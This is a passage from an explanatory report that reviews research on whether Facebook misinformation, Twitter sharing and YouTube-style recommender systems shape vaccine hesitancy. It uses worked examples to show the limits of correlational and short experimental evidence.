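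*Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) measured persuasion in experiments with 18,725 people. The researchers used crowd ratings and machine learning to extend the results to 13,206 links, which they matched to the viewing of about 233 million American users. They estimated that misinformation flagged by fact-checkers caused a drop of 0.05 points per user, while unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines caused a drop of 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

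Exposure accounted for most of the gap. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* gives the example of a Chicago Tribune article about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. More than 50 million people on Facebook saw it, over six times the views of all the flagged stories combined. If video works the same way, the testimonials YouTube's rules allow may spread more hesitancy than the claims they ban.

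The method assumes that the effects of separate stories add up, and that a story has the same effect on Facebook as in an experiment. If many of a story's readers had already decided against vaccination, the estimate is too high. The estimate also covers only links, not videos uploaded to Facebook itself, according to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*.

The 2.28 points are an estimate of what the stories did, whatever brought people to them. Estimating what a recommender did requires the extra exposure that it caused:

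effect of the recommender on intentions = (views with the recommender − views under the baseline) × (change in intention per view)

Nora and Paul, the two invented viewers, each watched 12 hesitant videos. If each video lowered their intention to vaccinate by 0.2 points, each viewer's intention fell by 2.4 points. Nora would have watched all 12 without recommendations, so recommendations caused none of her decline. Paul would have watched only three, so recommendations added nine videos and caused 1.8 points of his decline. For vaccine videos on YouTube, nobody has measured the effect per video or the number of views that recommendations add, and the added views are harder to measure.

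### Misinformation and vaccination by region

Studies that compare places need no experiment and can use actual vaccination rates. In *Online misinformation is linked to early COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy and refusal*, Pierri, Perry and colleagues (2022) located about 1.67 million American Twitter users by state. They calculated the share of each user's vaccine tweets that linked to low-credibility websites between January and March 2021, then averaged these shares for each state. They took vaccination rates from government records and hesitancy rates from more than 22 million responses to a survey on Facebook.

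States where users shared more misinformation had lower vaccination rates (a correlation of −0.49, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The link held after adjusting for how Republican each state was. Across 548 counties, more misinformation was also associated with more hesitancy, especially in Democratic counties.

A regional correlation can point the wrong way about individuals, as two invented counties of 1,000 people show:

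| | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw misinformation | 200 | 100 |
| Hesitant among them | 40 (20%) | 10 (10%) |
| Hesitant among everyone else | 260 of 800 (33%) | 190 of 900 (21%) |
| Hesitant overall | 30% | 20% |

County A has more misinformation and more hesitancy, yet in both counties the people who saw misinformation are less hesitant than their neighbours. That could happen if the counties differ in something else, such as trust in the local hospital. The real data can't rule this out, because the people who tweeted were not matched to the people who answered the survey. Pierri and colleagues also measured what people shared, not what they saw, and people who already oppose vaccines are more likely to share misinformation.

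The researchers used a Granger causality test to look for a direction of influence. They forecast each county's hesitancy from its previous six days, then added the county's recent misinformation to see whether the forecast improved. The forecast improved clearly for counties, where hesitancy rose about two to six days after misinformation, but only marginally for states.

Despite its name, the test shows only that one series helps predict another. If a local paper reported a death after vaccination, opponents might tweet about it that evening, while other residents might take several days to grow uneasy. Misinformation would then predict hesitancy even if nobody had read the tweets. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot show causation.

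The study is even weaker evidence about recommendation systems. Twitter ran the same ranking system in every county, so comparing counties can't show what would have happened without it. A tweet sharing an anti-vaccine article would also look the same whether the user found the article through Twitter's ranking, a friend's email or the website itself.

### Longer exposure and live feeds

Some newer experiments address one of the gaps in Liu's by lasting longer. For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive video creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. One group, which was paid for correct answers in quizzes about the videos, watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator, or 55 to 75 in total.

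Their policy views moved to the left by about 0.1 standard deviations compared with those of people who followed non-political creators, enough to take someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. The creators who mostly avoided politics had about as much effect on policy views as those who discussed it constantly, and participants trusted them more. A wellness or parenting channel that mentions vaccines a few times a year might have a similar advantage.

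This is the best evidence here that months of ordinary online videos can change opinions. But the researchers chose the creators and paid people for their attention, so the experiment measures persuasion, not the effect of a platform's recommender. It also concerned politics, and people who follow a creator on their own could respond differently because they may trust the creator more, as Chmel's team expects, or may already agree.

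Most longer experiments with vaccine messages test favourable ones. *Media Exposure and Its Association With Vaccine Attitudes, Intentions, and Hesitancy*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which 1,093 pregnant women received either usual care or access to a website about vaccines, with or without social media features. Both versions of the website improved attitudes among hesitant parents. It would be unethical to test the opposite effect by showing pregnant women anti-vaccine videos for several months.

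Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) used a browser extension to rerank what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. Five alternative rankings promoted content such as constructive posts or reliable news. Together they reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The effect is tiny, though the extension did not work on phones, where participants may have done much of their scrolling.

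Stray's team summarizes experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no effect on political attitudes from restoring chronological feeds or showing fewer reshared or like-minded posts. The participants had already used the platforms' usual ranking, and the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that such null results don't rule out an effect from ranking in earlier years.

They may also miss effects that spread between people. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form in groups, points out that changing a feed changes how people interact, so its effect on individual users may not carry over to a whole platform.

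A brief change to recommendations can also have effects that continue after it ends. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities telling users to go to bed. During the campaign week, randomly chosen users who got the promotion used the platform 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall. The increase lasted for weeks after the promotion ended. The researchers think the recommender had underestimated these users' interest in celebrities, learned from their reactions and kept serving related videos.

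The study did not measure beliefs, but it shows how one exposure can lead to many more on a platform that learns from what users watch, unlike Liu's site. A parent who watches one vaccine-hesitant video to the end may see others for weeks, and a 23-minute experiment would include only the first.

### From "no effect on opinion" to "only a reflection"

Null results on attitudes do not show that recommenders merely reflect what viewers want. Amplification is a difference in what people see, and a recommender can amplify a kind of video without soon causing a measurable change in its viewers' opinions.

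If YouTube's recommendations raised a group of parents' viewing from two vaccine-hesitant videos a month to eight, and each extra video moved them 0.1 points toward hesitancy on a 100-point scale, their exposure would quadruple but their average opinion would move by 0.6 points. On Liu's scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.006, less than a third of the smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect. As in the panel studies, a small average change can also come from a few people who changed a great deal. If one parent in 100 moved 60 points and the rest did not move, the average change would also be 0.6.

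Amplified exposure doesn't prove that people changed their minds, though critics of the platforms can treat it as proof. Tomlein's bots were recommended more anti-vaccine videos after watching 40 of them, but a father who watched the same 40 might already have rejected vaccines before he started. More of these videos could strengthen his view, bore him or make no difference. The short experiments make rapid, widespread changes of opinion unlikely, at least on the political issues they covered. They don't rule out a slow effect on undecided parents, and nobody has yet run a long experiment on a live video feed that measured these parents' opinions about vaccines.
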